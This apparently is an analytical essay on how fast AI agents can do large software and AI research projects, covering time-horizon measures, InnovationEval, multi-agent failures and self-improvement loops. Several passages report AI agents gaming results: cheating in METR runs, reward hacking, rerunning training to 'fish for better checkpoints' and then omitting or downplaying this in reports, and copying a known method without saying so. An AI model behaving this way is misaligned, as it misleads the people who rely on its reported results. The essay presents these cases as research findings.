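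Sumner guessed that porting Bun would have taken a team about a year without AI. If the same is true of GitHub's port, GitHub finished it about three and a half times faster. Both projects ended with about 800,000 lines of Rust, so the amount of code doesn't explain why GitHub's took nine times as long as Bun's. GitHub had to keep the old and new parts working together at every stage, and people reviewed the changes as they went in. Both probably slowed the work, but neither company tried the other's approach, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

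A port is easier than a new program because most of the decisions have already been made. The old program defines what the new one should do, even in odd cases that nobody wrote down. Its files provide a way to divide the work, with the connections between the pieces already in place. The tests let an agent find out quickly whether a change worked, and the failing tests show what remains to be done. In Liang's model, almost all the small decisions in such a job are routine. Bun's port was also easier because its tests happened to be written in TypeScript and could run unchanged on the Rust version.

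The builders of a new program have to decide what it should do and then write tests for behaviour that doesn't exist yet. If the same agents write the program and its tests, they can build the same misunderstanding into both, and every test will still pass. The bank is in a fairly good position because its agents have an old payment program to copy. But it has no earlier system from which to learn how a thousand agents should work together, or what a good result from them would look like.

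### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability. METR pays professionals to do many of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

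chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the time horizon at 50 percent success, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 40 hours and b at 1, an agent has a 50 percent chance of success on a 40-hour task and an 80 percent chance on a 10-hour one.

Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024, according to Anthropic. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in early 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The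 horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

A horizon of a week refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee would often need less time.

The figures for the strongest models are very rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated. R&D World reports that discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of its figures for the model robust. Timing people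 on long tasks is expensive, so in an earlier version of the suite METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. Most of the human times in the new suite are also estimates.

Doubling the length of task an AI system can complete is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changes with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to what METR assumes, so the finding discounts the steep rise of 2024 and early 2025 more than the doublings since.

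For large projects, the most useful part of METR's definition is that a task must not split easily into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals another fault. The Bun port saved an estimated three years of engineers' labour, but it doesn't show a three-year time horizon, because 64 agents could divide the work. METR's long tasks are closer to the work on a project's critical path, which extra agents can't shorten much.

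The measure's main gap is that nearly all the original tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Companies can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and an automatic check rewards the successful ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes why this works less well when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

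### Research towards a goal that people have set

Some research has the same advantages as porting software. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the incident and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. The engineer set the goal, and Claude could check its work by seeing whether the jobs crashed or kept running.

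This example matters for the 12-month project because rescuing training runs is part of its slow 4 months. OpenAI has described a similar but larger job. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol needed only a brief prompt to find the training settings, choose the chips and run the script for the smaller model's final training. An OpenAI employee later qualified this account. Even in the original account, Sol ran a training process, and nobody said it had invented a new one.

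Anthropic tests every new Claude model on research with a fixed goal. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

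Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure is not a speedup of real training. The figure depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and engineers have usually removed most of the obvious waste from the code behind an expensive training run. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. The human figure is harder to use because it gives the time a person takes to reach a fourfold speedup and doesn't show how far the same person would get in a month.

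In the test, people had chosen both the measure of success and the program to improve. Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a project on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can study it today by training a strong model on a weak model's imperfect answers and seeing how good the strong model becomes. The score is

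share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor is 60 percent accuracy and the ceiling is 80 percent, recovering half the gap means reaching 70 percent.

Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97 percent. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with each other as they worked in parallel. They used about 800 hours in total and $18,000 of computing power. Two people working ordinary hours put in about 80 hours in a week, so the agents had around ten times as much working time. But a company could run ten agents day and night and finish 800 hours of work in a little over three days, which makes the result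 more impressive in calendar time than the comparison of hours suggests.

The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This is a common danger when anyone, human or AI, spends a long time improving a single score, because some of the changes that raise it will work only on the models and data used in the experiment. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, which could measure success only in the small experiment. A company that wanted to use the discovery would have to test it again on a large model, which would still take as long as training that model.

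Difficult, open-ended research can still suit agents well if its results are easy to check. Nobody could have told the agents at OpenAI which steps would settle the Navier–Stokes problem, but mathematicians can check a finished proof line by line without building anything. It is much slower and more expensive to find out whether a training method works on a large model.

### Choosing what to try next

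A research project involves hundreds of small choices about what to do next, and a bad one can waste days. To test whether Claude chooses better than people, Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as a model's unexpectedly poor benchmark score. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Various Claude models then proposed a next step after seeing only the work up to that moment. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

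Anthropic had a judge compare models' proposals with researchers' choices that Anthropic already knew were poor. The judge preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time in April 2026. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20 percent of the time.

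Suppose a share m of a researcher's choices are as poor as those in the first set, and the rest are as good as those in the second. The model would then win in 0.64m + 0.20(1 − m) of cases, which exceeds one half only if m is more than about 68 percent. Few researchers at a leading AI company can make poor choices that often, so a researcher who always followed Claude's advice in April 2026 would probably have done worse. Claude would have been more useful as a second opinion, particularly for a researcher who already suspected an investigation had gone wrong.

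Nobody carried out the models' proposals, so the judge had to estimate where they would have led, although it had access to the outcome of the human choice. A judge from the same family of models may also rate ideas that resemble its own more highly. The second set guards against a general bias towards Claude's answers, because a judge with that bias would have rated them higher in that set too. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent in about five months seems fairly solid evidence that the models' proposals are getting better, since every model was tested on the same moments.

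The newer METR tasks test larger judgements. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, a year after placing every model clearly below it. Kinniment and colleagues had only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement is a trend.

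Hong (2026) got a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. The six included the two leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

### InnovationEval: rediscovering a recent invention

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), provides some of the most direct evidence on whether agents can invent something useful for AI research. It takes a recent paper in which human researchers improved on the best existing method, and tests whether AI models whose training data ended before the paper came out can achieve as large an improvement on their own.

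For the first round, Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO is a form of post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on large amounts of text into one that performs well at particular tasks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Any new method was allowed, and Epoch AI compared its gain over the existing method with SDPO's. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent's method that scored 55 would have achieved half the gain.

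Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 100 AI training chips for 30 hours, and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop. Epoch AI set the goal and the measure of success, as Anthropic had done in the weak-to-strong project. Epoch AI's researchers then checked the agents' code, results and reasoning by hand.

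Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method also slowed training down, and almost any method looks better with more training time. When Epoch AI compared the scores after similar amounts of training time and left out gains that didn't come from the method, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

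Both agents overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Suppose a method has no effect, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average gain over ten runs will be close to zero, but the best run will typically show a gain of about 1.5 points. The agents' reasoning shows that they understood this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

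This behaviour reduces trust and also slows the work. If people have to check every result by hand before anyone can build on it, human review becomes the slow step again, as it did with Anthropic's code. In a large team of agents, one agent's inflated result could also mislead many others before a person noticed.

While Epoch AI was preparing its report, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, but they still didn't match the original. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck alongside having them. This is somewhat surprising because agents implemented a far larger design in the Bun port,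 but those agents could run a test and learn within minutes what was wrong. A poor score from a training run can come from a bad idea, a mistake in the code or settings that need adjusting, and an agent can't tell which from the score alone.

The 15 percent in InnovationEval and the 97 percent in the weak-to-strong project are measured from different baselines. Zero was the performance of a weak supervisor in Anthropic's project, and in InnovationEval it was the performance of a strong method that researchers had already refined. Epoch AI's agents also faced a tougher human benchmark, a published success, while Anthropic's were compared with two people who had a week.

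Papers like the one on SDPO report the successes from a much larger number of attempts, most of which failed and were never published. A typical human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have found nothing. InnovationEval therefore shows that two leading models with that budget did not match a good result that humans had found. It can't show how the models compare with an average researcher, and one paper isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Another paper might have suited the agents better or worse, and an area with faster experiments would have allowed them many more attempts.

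Because the test uses a single known method, it also can't be reused with newer models, which learn from more recent text that may describe the method. Epoch AI has to find a newer paper every time, and if the next model scores higher, that may be partly because the new paper was easier to match. Epoch AI plans to expand the test and repeat it. With a dozen papers, one lucky or unlucky choice would matter much less, and testing a few human teams with the same budget would help show whether 15 percent is a poor or an ordinary result.

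## Letting AI design the agent team

Cursor's engineers had to find out by trial and error how to organise hundreds of agents. If AI is to build large coordinated systems in weeks, it will probably have to do this work too.

The builders of a multi-agent system decide how to split the task, which agents can message each other, what the system remembers, who checks the work, and when to stop. In the bank's project, each agent could take one old source file or one banking function, such as refunds. The refund agent might write directly to the agent that handles account balances, or only to a coordinator. The shared memory could hold every message, which soon becomes too much to read, or only summaries, which may omit a necessary fact. A checker could be another agent, a test program or a person. Without a rule for when to stop, the team may deliver an incomplete program or keep revising until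 the budget runs out.

These decisions affect one another. Splitting the work by file gives each agent a small job, but one refund may pass through dozens of files, so the agents have to exchange more messages. Sometimes it is best not to use a team. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that a single agent with the same tools and information often does as well as a team, at much lower cost.

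### Where teams break down

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the standard catalogue of what goes wrong in multi-agent systems. It sorts the failures of seven popular systems into 14 kinds, in three groups. Some come from the system's design, such as unclear roles or missing constraints. Others arise between agents, for example when one ignores what another has told it. The rest are checking failures, where the result isn't tested or the test misses the fault.

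The systems they studied are old by late-2026 standards, but the same problems persist. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies the catalogue to agents that can consult a stronger model. The most common errors in the failed runs were ignoring another agent's input and checking work incorrectly.

Small error rates add up in a large team. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) uses the logs from Cemri's project to estimate that a handoff, in which one agent gives a job to another, stays on target 97.7 percent of the time under a narrow definition of failure and 94.4 percent under a broader one. At those rates, between 23 and 56 handoffs would go wrong in a project with 1,000. Newer models may well do better, and the estimate treats handoffs as independent, so these numbers only indicate the scale of the problem.

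Whether a team recovers from its mistakes seems to matter more than how many it makes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of models debate questions in medicine, finance, coding and other fields. Reasoning errors occurred in 35 percent of debates, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Agents settled on an answer too early in 71 percent of the debates that ended with a wrong answer, compared with 20 percent of those that ended with a right one. Many of the failures began in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers.

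Pitre and colleagues also compared team designs on the same questions. Neither going from three agents to seven nor giving them explicit roles or a hierarchy significantly reduced failures. Letting the agents look things up cut the failure rate from 75 to 36 percent on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The models were open-weight, some of them very small, and debating one question is simpler than building a large AI system. Still, the result suggests that an automated designer that only changed which agents talk to each other could miss the change that helps most.

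Stronger models have some of the same weaknesses. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs with agents built on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private files. Whether the lead agent contacted the others depended mostly on whether its instructions mentioned who held the missing documents. In one legal case, the lead said that an expert's report had not been provided, although another agent had it and the lead had never asked for it.

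Leads also often submitted the finished work before their colleagues had replied, especially in larger teams. No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Checking should be easier for agents that share an owner and a workspace than it was for these agents. But the bank's system would have to deal with card networks and other banks, whose agents would have separate owners.

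An engineer could address several of these failures with a rule in the harness. For example, the software could refuse to accept the final result while a request is unanswered. But it would then need to distinguish a slow agent from one that will never answer, or the whole team could wait forever. Because a rule can create new problems like this one, designers usually have to try it before they know whether it helps.

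### The design loop

Automated design turns this trial and error into a loop. An AI model reads the current harness and the records of earlier runs, and proposes a change. The changed system attempts a set of test tasks, and a program scores the results. If the score improves, the new version replaces the old one and the loop starts again.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, a 2024 paper by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, described an early search over agent designs. Later systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrite their own code. That system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely practical, so today's systems rely on tests.

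Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used the method to improve an agent that does AI research. Their system, AIDE², consists of one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the research agent edits a piece of code again and again to improve a measurable result, such as the accuracy of a small model, until it has spent a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The grade of each new version a is its average result over T test tasks:

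g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Each r is the result on one task, measured on data the research agent never sees. This makes it harder for a version to score well by tailoring its answers to the data. The fixed budget also prevents a version from scoring higher just by using more resources. The underlying models stay the same, so any real gain comes from the harness.

AIDE² ran without human help for eight days and proposed 99 rewrites, of which it kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco AI's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites, so luck plays a considerable part.

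The changes were sensible engineering. The original agent always worked on its current best solution and included the full history of its attempts in every request to the model. The final version alternates between several strategies, which helps when one of them stops yielding improvements, and sends a short summary instead of the history. On the outside benchmarks, the summaries made a typical request 7 to 50 times shorter, leaving more of the budget for new attempts. Some additions did nothing. For example, one rule was meant to avoid choosing solutions with lucky scores, but when the researchers replayed it on later runs, it had never changed a choice. They also say the final agent is hard to interpret, which would make it harder to put into a product.

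The best of 99 noisy results can win by chance, as can the best of the repeated training runs in InnovationEval. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four benchmarks that they had not used to select it, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the tasks in the loop. It matched or beat the company's own agent on all four. The final agent was also less prone to reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is meant to measure. On a separate set of tasks, its reward-hacking rate was 32 percent, compared with 55 percent for the original agent and 39 percent for the company's agent.

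The experiment shows that a loop can find improvements in about a week that an experienced team had not made, once people have written a starting version, chosen the test tasks and built the scoring. The loop also needed an agent to propose the rewrites, and it used the company's own, which was the product of two years of work. It is therefore misleading to divide those two years by the loop's eight days and claim a speedup of about 90 times.

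The researchers then had an improved agent from halfway through the run control the outer loop, to see whether it was better at improving agents than the company's agent. After three runs each, the average grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the company's. The test was inconclusive because there were so few runs and their results varied so much, and Srikanth and colleagues considered a conclusive version too expensive.

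### Whether the loop needs a score

Most of the time and money in such a loop goes into running the test tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that leaves them out. A coding agent reads its own source code, lists seven weaknesses and proposes a fix for each. It builds each fix into a separate copy of its original code. Simple test programs check that the seven new versions run and that their parts connect properly. The model then compares their code, selects changes that fit together, and combines them in one new version. If this version passes a stricter check of the same kind, it replaces the old one.

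In one round, for example, one version could now read a program's complete output, and another could see whether a command had succeeded. The combined version could do both.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with two systems that do use scores, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). All three started from the same agent and used the same DeepSeek model. DGM and HGM tuned the agent on 60 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The researchers then tested the resulting agents on those tasks and on two other coding benchmarks.

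| | SWE-bench Pro (tuning tasks for DGM and HGM) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 |

DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the tasks they had practised on and almost nothing on other tasks. ELITE did slightly worse on the practised tasks but better on the others, and finished much sooner. With a model from the Qwen family instead, HGM's gains carried over to other tasks, though ELITE's were still larger. The researchers ran DGM and HGM only once with that model, so the difference between models may be partly due to chance.

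AIDE² also selects by score, and its gains held up on outside benchmarks. It used three types of task and graded every version on hidden data, which probably helped. The two studies differ in too many ways to be sure, but anyone using a scored loop has good reason to vary the test tasks.

ELITE still needs some automatic checks. Without the simple test programs, its average over the three benchmarks fell to 52 percent, well below the starting agent's 63 percent. Those programs can only show that a new version works at all, so ELITE cannot detect a drop in score. In one run that the researchers examined closely, it accepted five new versions, and the score fell twice.

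This approach works when a capable model can spot a weakness by reading the code, such as a coding agent's inability to see whether its commands succeed. Faults in a team are often harder to foresee, as Sumner found when his agents began undoing each other's work. A much more capable designer might foresee more of them, but ELITE provides little evidence about that because it was tested only on improving single agents.

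### What the testing costs

*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured whether improving an agent as it works is worth the extra tokens. Agents did a sequence of software tasks and learned from each one before starting the next. The "RSI tax" is the number of tokens used to improve the agent rather than to do the tasks. The paper compared several elaborate methods with a very simple one, in which the agent keeps about a page of notes and revises them after failures, without testing whether the new notes help.

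The notes matched or beat three elaborate methods in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and used 66 to 71 percent fewer tokens on average. Verification, which meant running old and new versions of the agent on past tasks to see which was better, made up 75 to 94 percent of the elaborate methods' RSI tax. All three methods used more resources on the tax than on the work itself.

On a set of 89 tasks, an agent produced by a method called Meta-Harness used fewer tokens than the agent with notes, 184 million compared with 214 million. But Meta-Harness used far more in total, because improving its agent took another 578 million tokens, while the notes took less than 1 million. The agent with notes also solved slightly more tasks.

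A company with more work to do might reach the opposite conclusion. Meta-Harness saved about 0.34 million tokens per task, so after roughly 1,700 tasks the savings would equal the 578 million tokens it used, if the saving per task lasted and the company stopped using tokens for further improvement. A large AI company runs far more tasks than that. The experiment had only 89 tasks in one sequence and 15 in each of the others, which favours methods that use few tokens for improvement. Zhang and colleagues also ran each method in only one order of tasks, so small differences in accuracy may not be reliable.

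Tokens measure cost, but a company in a hurry may care more about time. If it has enough computers, it can test ten versions at once, which costs as much as testing them one after another but takes a tenth as long. Verification therefore lengthens the schedule mainly when each test is slow or when the next proposal depends on the result of the previous test.

### Improving the team itself

AIDE² and ELITE improve the harness of a single agent. Two other systems deal more directly with how agents work together.

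*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a leader agent that directs a small group of researcher agents. Each researcher works on the whole problem, and the leader assigns it an approach and decides which findings to pass on. Every finding is supposed to come with its source, the conditions under which it held and any remaining doubts. The leader can share an unsolved problem with only one additional researcher, so that the whole team doesn't pursue the same uncertain diagnosis. It can send solutions with new supporting evidence to everyone who might use them. After each project, the leader reviews the records and may revise the researchers' instructions, knowledge and skills for the next one.

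To find out which parts of this help, the researchers had four agents write GPU kernels, small programs that perform a calculation on a graphics chip. The agents worked independently, with shared experience, or with shared experience and specialised roles. The researchers compared these three arrangements for two models on four tasks. In one of the eight comparisons, no arrangement produced a working program.

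Sharing with roles produced the fastest program in all seven remaining cases, beating independent work by 2 to 28 percent. Sharing without roles had mixed results. On one task, the weaker model's program took 11.9 milliseconds after independent work, 15.6 after sharing without roles and 10.5 after sharing with roles. A plausible explanation is that shared findings draw agents towards the same idea unless each has a reason to pursue its own. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how different the agents' ideas were, so this is a guess.

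Roles made no detectable difference in the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, perhaps because of the type of task. The question in a debate usually has one right answer, whereas there are many ways to speed up a program, and agents with different roles can try more of them. This fits Trammell's argument that extra researchers help only if they have different plans.

The full system also beat OpenAI's Codex working towards a set goal, on all six measures and with both models. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the gain of 2.2 percentage points amounts to two more tasks out of 89. In the GPU kernel tests, Codex and each researcher in the team had one hour, so the team used more working time in total. This is a fair comparison for engineering time, since a company may be glad to pay for several agents to get a better result in the same hour, but it doesn't show that the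 team used its resources more efficiently. The study also didn't measure what happens with more agents, or whether the reviews after each project improve later ones, which is the part closest to AI redesigning its own team.

### Learning to delegate

A lead agent has to decide which jobs to hand out, and a poor division of work can undo the advantage of having a team. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to make this decision better. Their method, LEAD-RL, changes the model itself, while the systems above change only the software around it.

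They measure the result with a count of steps along the critical path. The lead hands out jobs in rounds, the subagents in a round work at the same time, and the lead waits for all of them. The count is therefore

critical-path steps = lead's steps + the sum, over all rounds, of the longest subagent's steps

Suppose the lead takes 20 steps and hands out five jobs in one round. Four take 10 steps each and the fifth takes 60. The team performs 120 steps, but the critical path is 20 + 60 = 80. If the lead adds five more subagents with 10-step jobs, the team performs 170 steps and the critical path is still 80. To finish sooner, the lead has to split the 60-step job. Dividing it into three independent 20-step jobs would reduce the critical path to 40.

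Wu and colleagues also report an "idealized speedup", which is the total number of steps divided by the number of critical-path steps. It is 120/80 = 1.5 in the original example and 170/80, or about 2.1, with the five extra subagents, even though the answer arrives no sooner. A team can raise this number by doing unnecessary work, so it means little unless we also know the quality of the answers and the length of the critical path.

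One problem in training such a team is deciding which agents deserve credit. If every agent gets the same reward when the final answer is right, a subagent that sent a misleading report is still rewarded when the lead ignores it and answers correctly. LEAD-RL uses a separate model to judge whether each report was helpful, neutral or harmful, and never penalises a helpful report or rewards a harmful one because of the team's result.

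The researchers tested the method on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Before their training, one model answered 59 percent of the questions correctly alone and 58 percent with subagents. Afterwards, it answered 66.5 percent correctly alone and 73.5 percent with subagents. Compared with training that gave every agent the same credit, LEAD-RL improved accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and shortened the critical path from 323 to 244 steps.

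The idealized speedup barely changed during training, rising from 1.69 to 1.71. The model mainly learned to get more useful work from its subagents. The final figure was the highest among the systems compared, but it excludes delays from slow tools, messages and queues for computing power. These teams were answering questions, and a project with thousands of separate files might allow much more parallel work. But a speedup below twofold is far less than the claim requires.

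LEAD-RL also depends on questions with known answers, because training uses the correct answer both to judge each report and to set the final reward. A company can collect many such questions about facts on the web, but it has few examples of large building projects for which it knows the best division of labour, and each new example takes a long time to produce.

### From four agents to a thousand

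The experiments cover single agents and small groups. AIDE² could test 99 rewrites in eight days because each took only about two hours. Testing a design for a thousand agents on a realistic project would take much longer.

If each trial took 11 days and $165,000 worth of AI use, as the Bun port did, testing 99 designs one after another would take three years and cost about $16 million. Testing seven at a time would cut the time to about five months, at the same cost. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but five months of designing the team would by itself exceed a schedule of weeks.

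Testing each design on a small job with a small team would be much quicker. However, some problems appear only at a larger scale, like the queues for Cursor's shared file and single reviewer. A loop that tested only teams of four might have kept both. Designers could test most ideas on small teams, but they would still need to test the best few on large ones.

A company can also start work with an imperfect design and repair it along the way, as Sumner and Carlini did. If an AI supervisor watched the logs and made such repairs itself, the company would need no separate design phase, and design would add little time to the project. This seems more likely to save time than a long search for the best team. It suits work like a software port, where tests quickly reveal mistakes, better than work where the team learns only at the end that it has built the wrong thing.

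A superintelligent designer might also need far fewer trials than AIDE² did, because it could reject most bad ideas without testing them. Five 11-day trials run in sequence would take 55 days. To finish in under a month, it would have to run some trials in parallel, use only two, or shorten each one.

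## Whether simulation can replace real trials

If a designer could test a thousand-agent team in simulation, it might not need five 11-day trials. It could try many designs, correct their faults and build only the best one. The simulation would have to be much faster than a trial, rank the designs correctly and reveal the same serious faults. The designer would also have to know when the simulation is unreliable and a real trial is necessary.

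Suppose the designer simulates n designs, which takes s days each, and then runs k real trials, which take r days each. If everything happens one after another,

testing time = n × s + k × r

Simulating 100 designs at an hour each takes about 4 days, and two 11-day real trials add 22, for a total of about 26 days, compared with 55 days for five real trials. Trammell points out that a good simulator can also test designs in parallel, but that shortens only the 4 days of simulation. The time saved depends mostly on how many real trials the simulation replaces.

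A company has four alternatives to a real trial. It can run a small version of the system and extrapolate. It can ask an AI model to predict the result without running anything. It can build the whole system but connect it to simulated users and a simulated environment. Or it can replace the agents with a simplified model of how a group of them behaves.

### Small runs and what they miss

Small training runs save a lot of time. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied language models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single chip. A full-scale training run can take three months. But the saving is useful only if the methods that work best in small models also work best in large ones.

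Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. A new method that matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the computing power has a gain of 10. Most of the methods they tested had small gains that stayed about the same at every scale, so a small run would have given the right answer. The exception was the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. Its gain was about 8 at a low performance target and 29 at a higher one, and they estimated that it reached 77 at the scale of 2017's training runs. They estimated that the total gain from all the methods they considered was under 100 at small scale and about 3,360 at 2023 scale.

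A small run can mislead a designer about which method will work better at a larger scale. In a hypothetical small run, method A has a gain of 4 and method B a gain of 2, so the designer chooses A. But A's gain is the same at every scale, while B's grows by 50% with each tenfold increase in computing power. With a million times as much computing power, A's gain is still 4 and B's is 2 × 1.5⁶, or about 23.

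A designer who tested each method at several small sizes would see that B's gain is growing. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage using models of no more than 29 million parameters. But their large-scale figures are extrapolations and depend heavily on the exact slope of the curves. In the example, measuring B's growth as 1.4 or 1.6 instead of 1.5 would change the predicted gain from 23 to 15 or 34.

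A bad extrapolation can also go unnoticed for years. In 2020, researchers concluded from fairly small training runs that developers should use extra computing power mainly to make models larger, and increase training data much less. A 2022 study found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Both rules work about equally well within the range tested in 2020, so the mistake mattered only in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 scale, the 2020 rule required 3.7 times as much computing power as the 2022 rule to reach the same performance.

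Lourie and colleagues blame many such failures on careless tuning. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Only 8 percent of randomly chosen settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best performance, compared with 28 percent for a 134-million-parameter model. When the researchers tried 16 settings at each size, they found no reliable trend. With 256 settings, the trend across models of up to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the performance of a 268-million-parameter model. These runs don't depend on each other, so a company with enough chips can do them all at once.

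That result is encouraging, but the largest AI models are thousands of times bigger than the models in this test. Lourie and colleagues trust small runs more for choosing between two designs than for predicting exact scores, because small errors compound. They also limit their conclusions to changes in the model, since changes in the training data probably need other methods.

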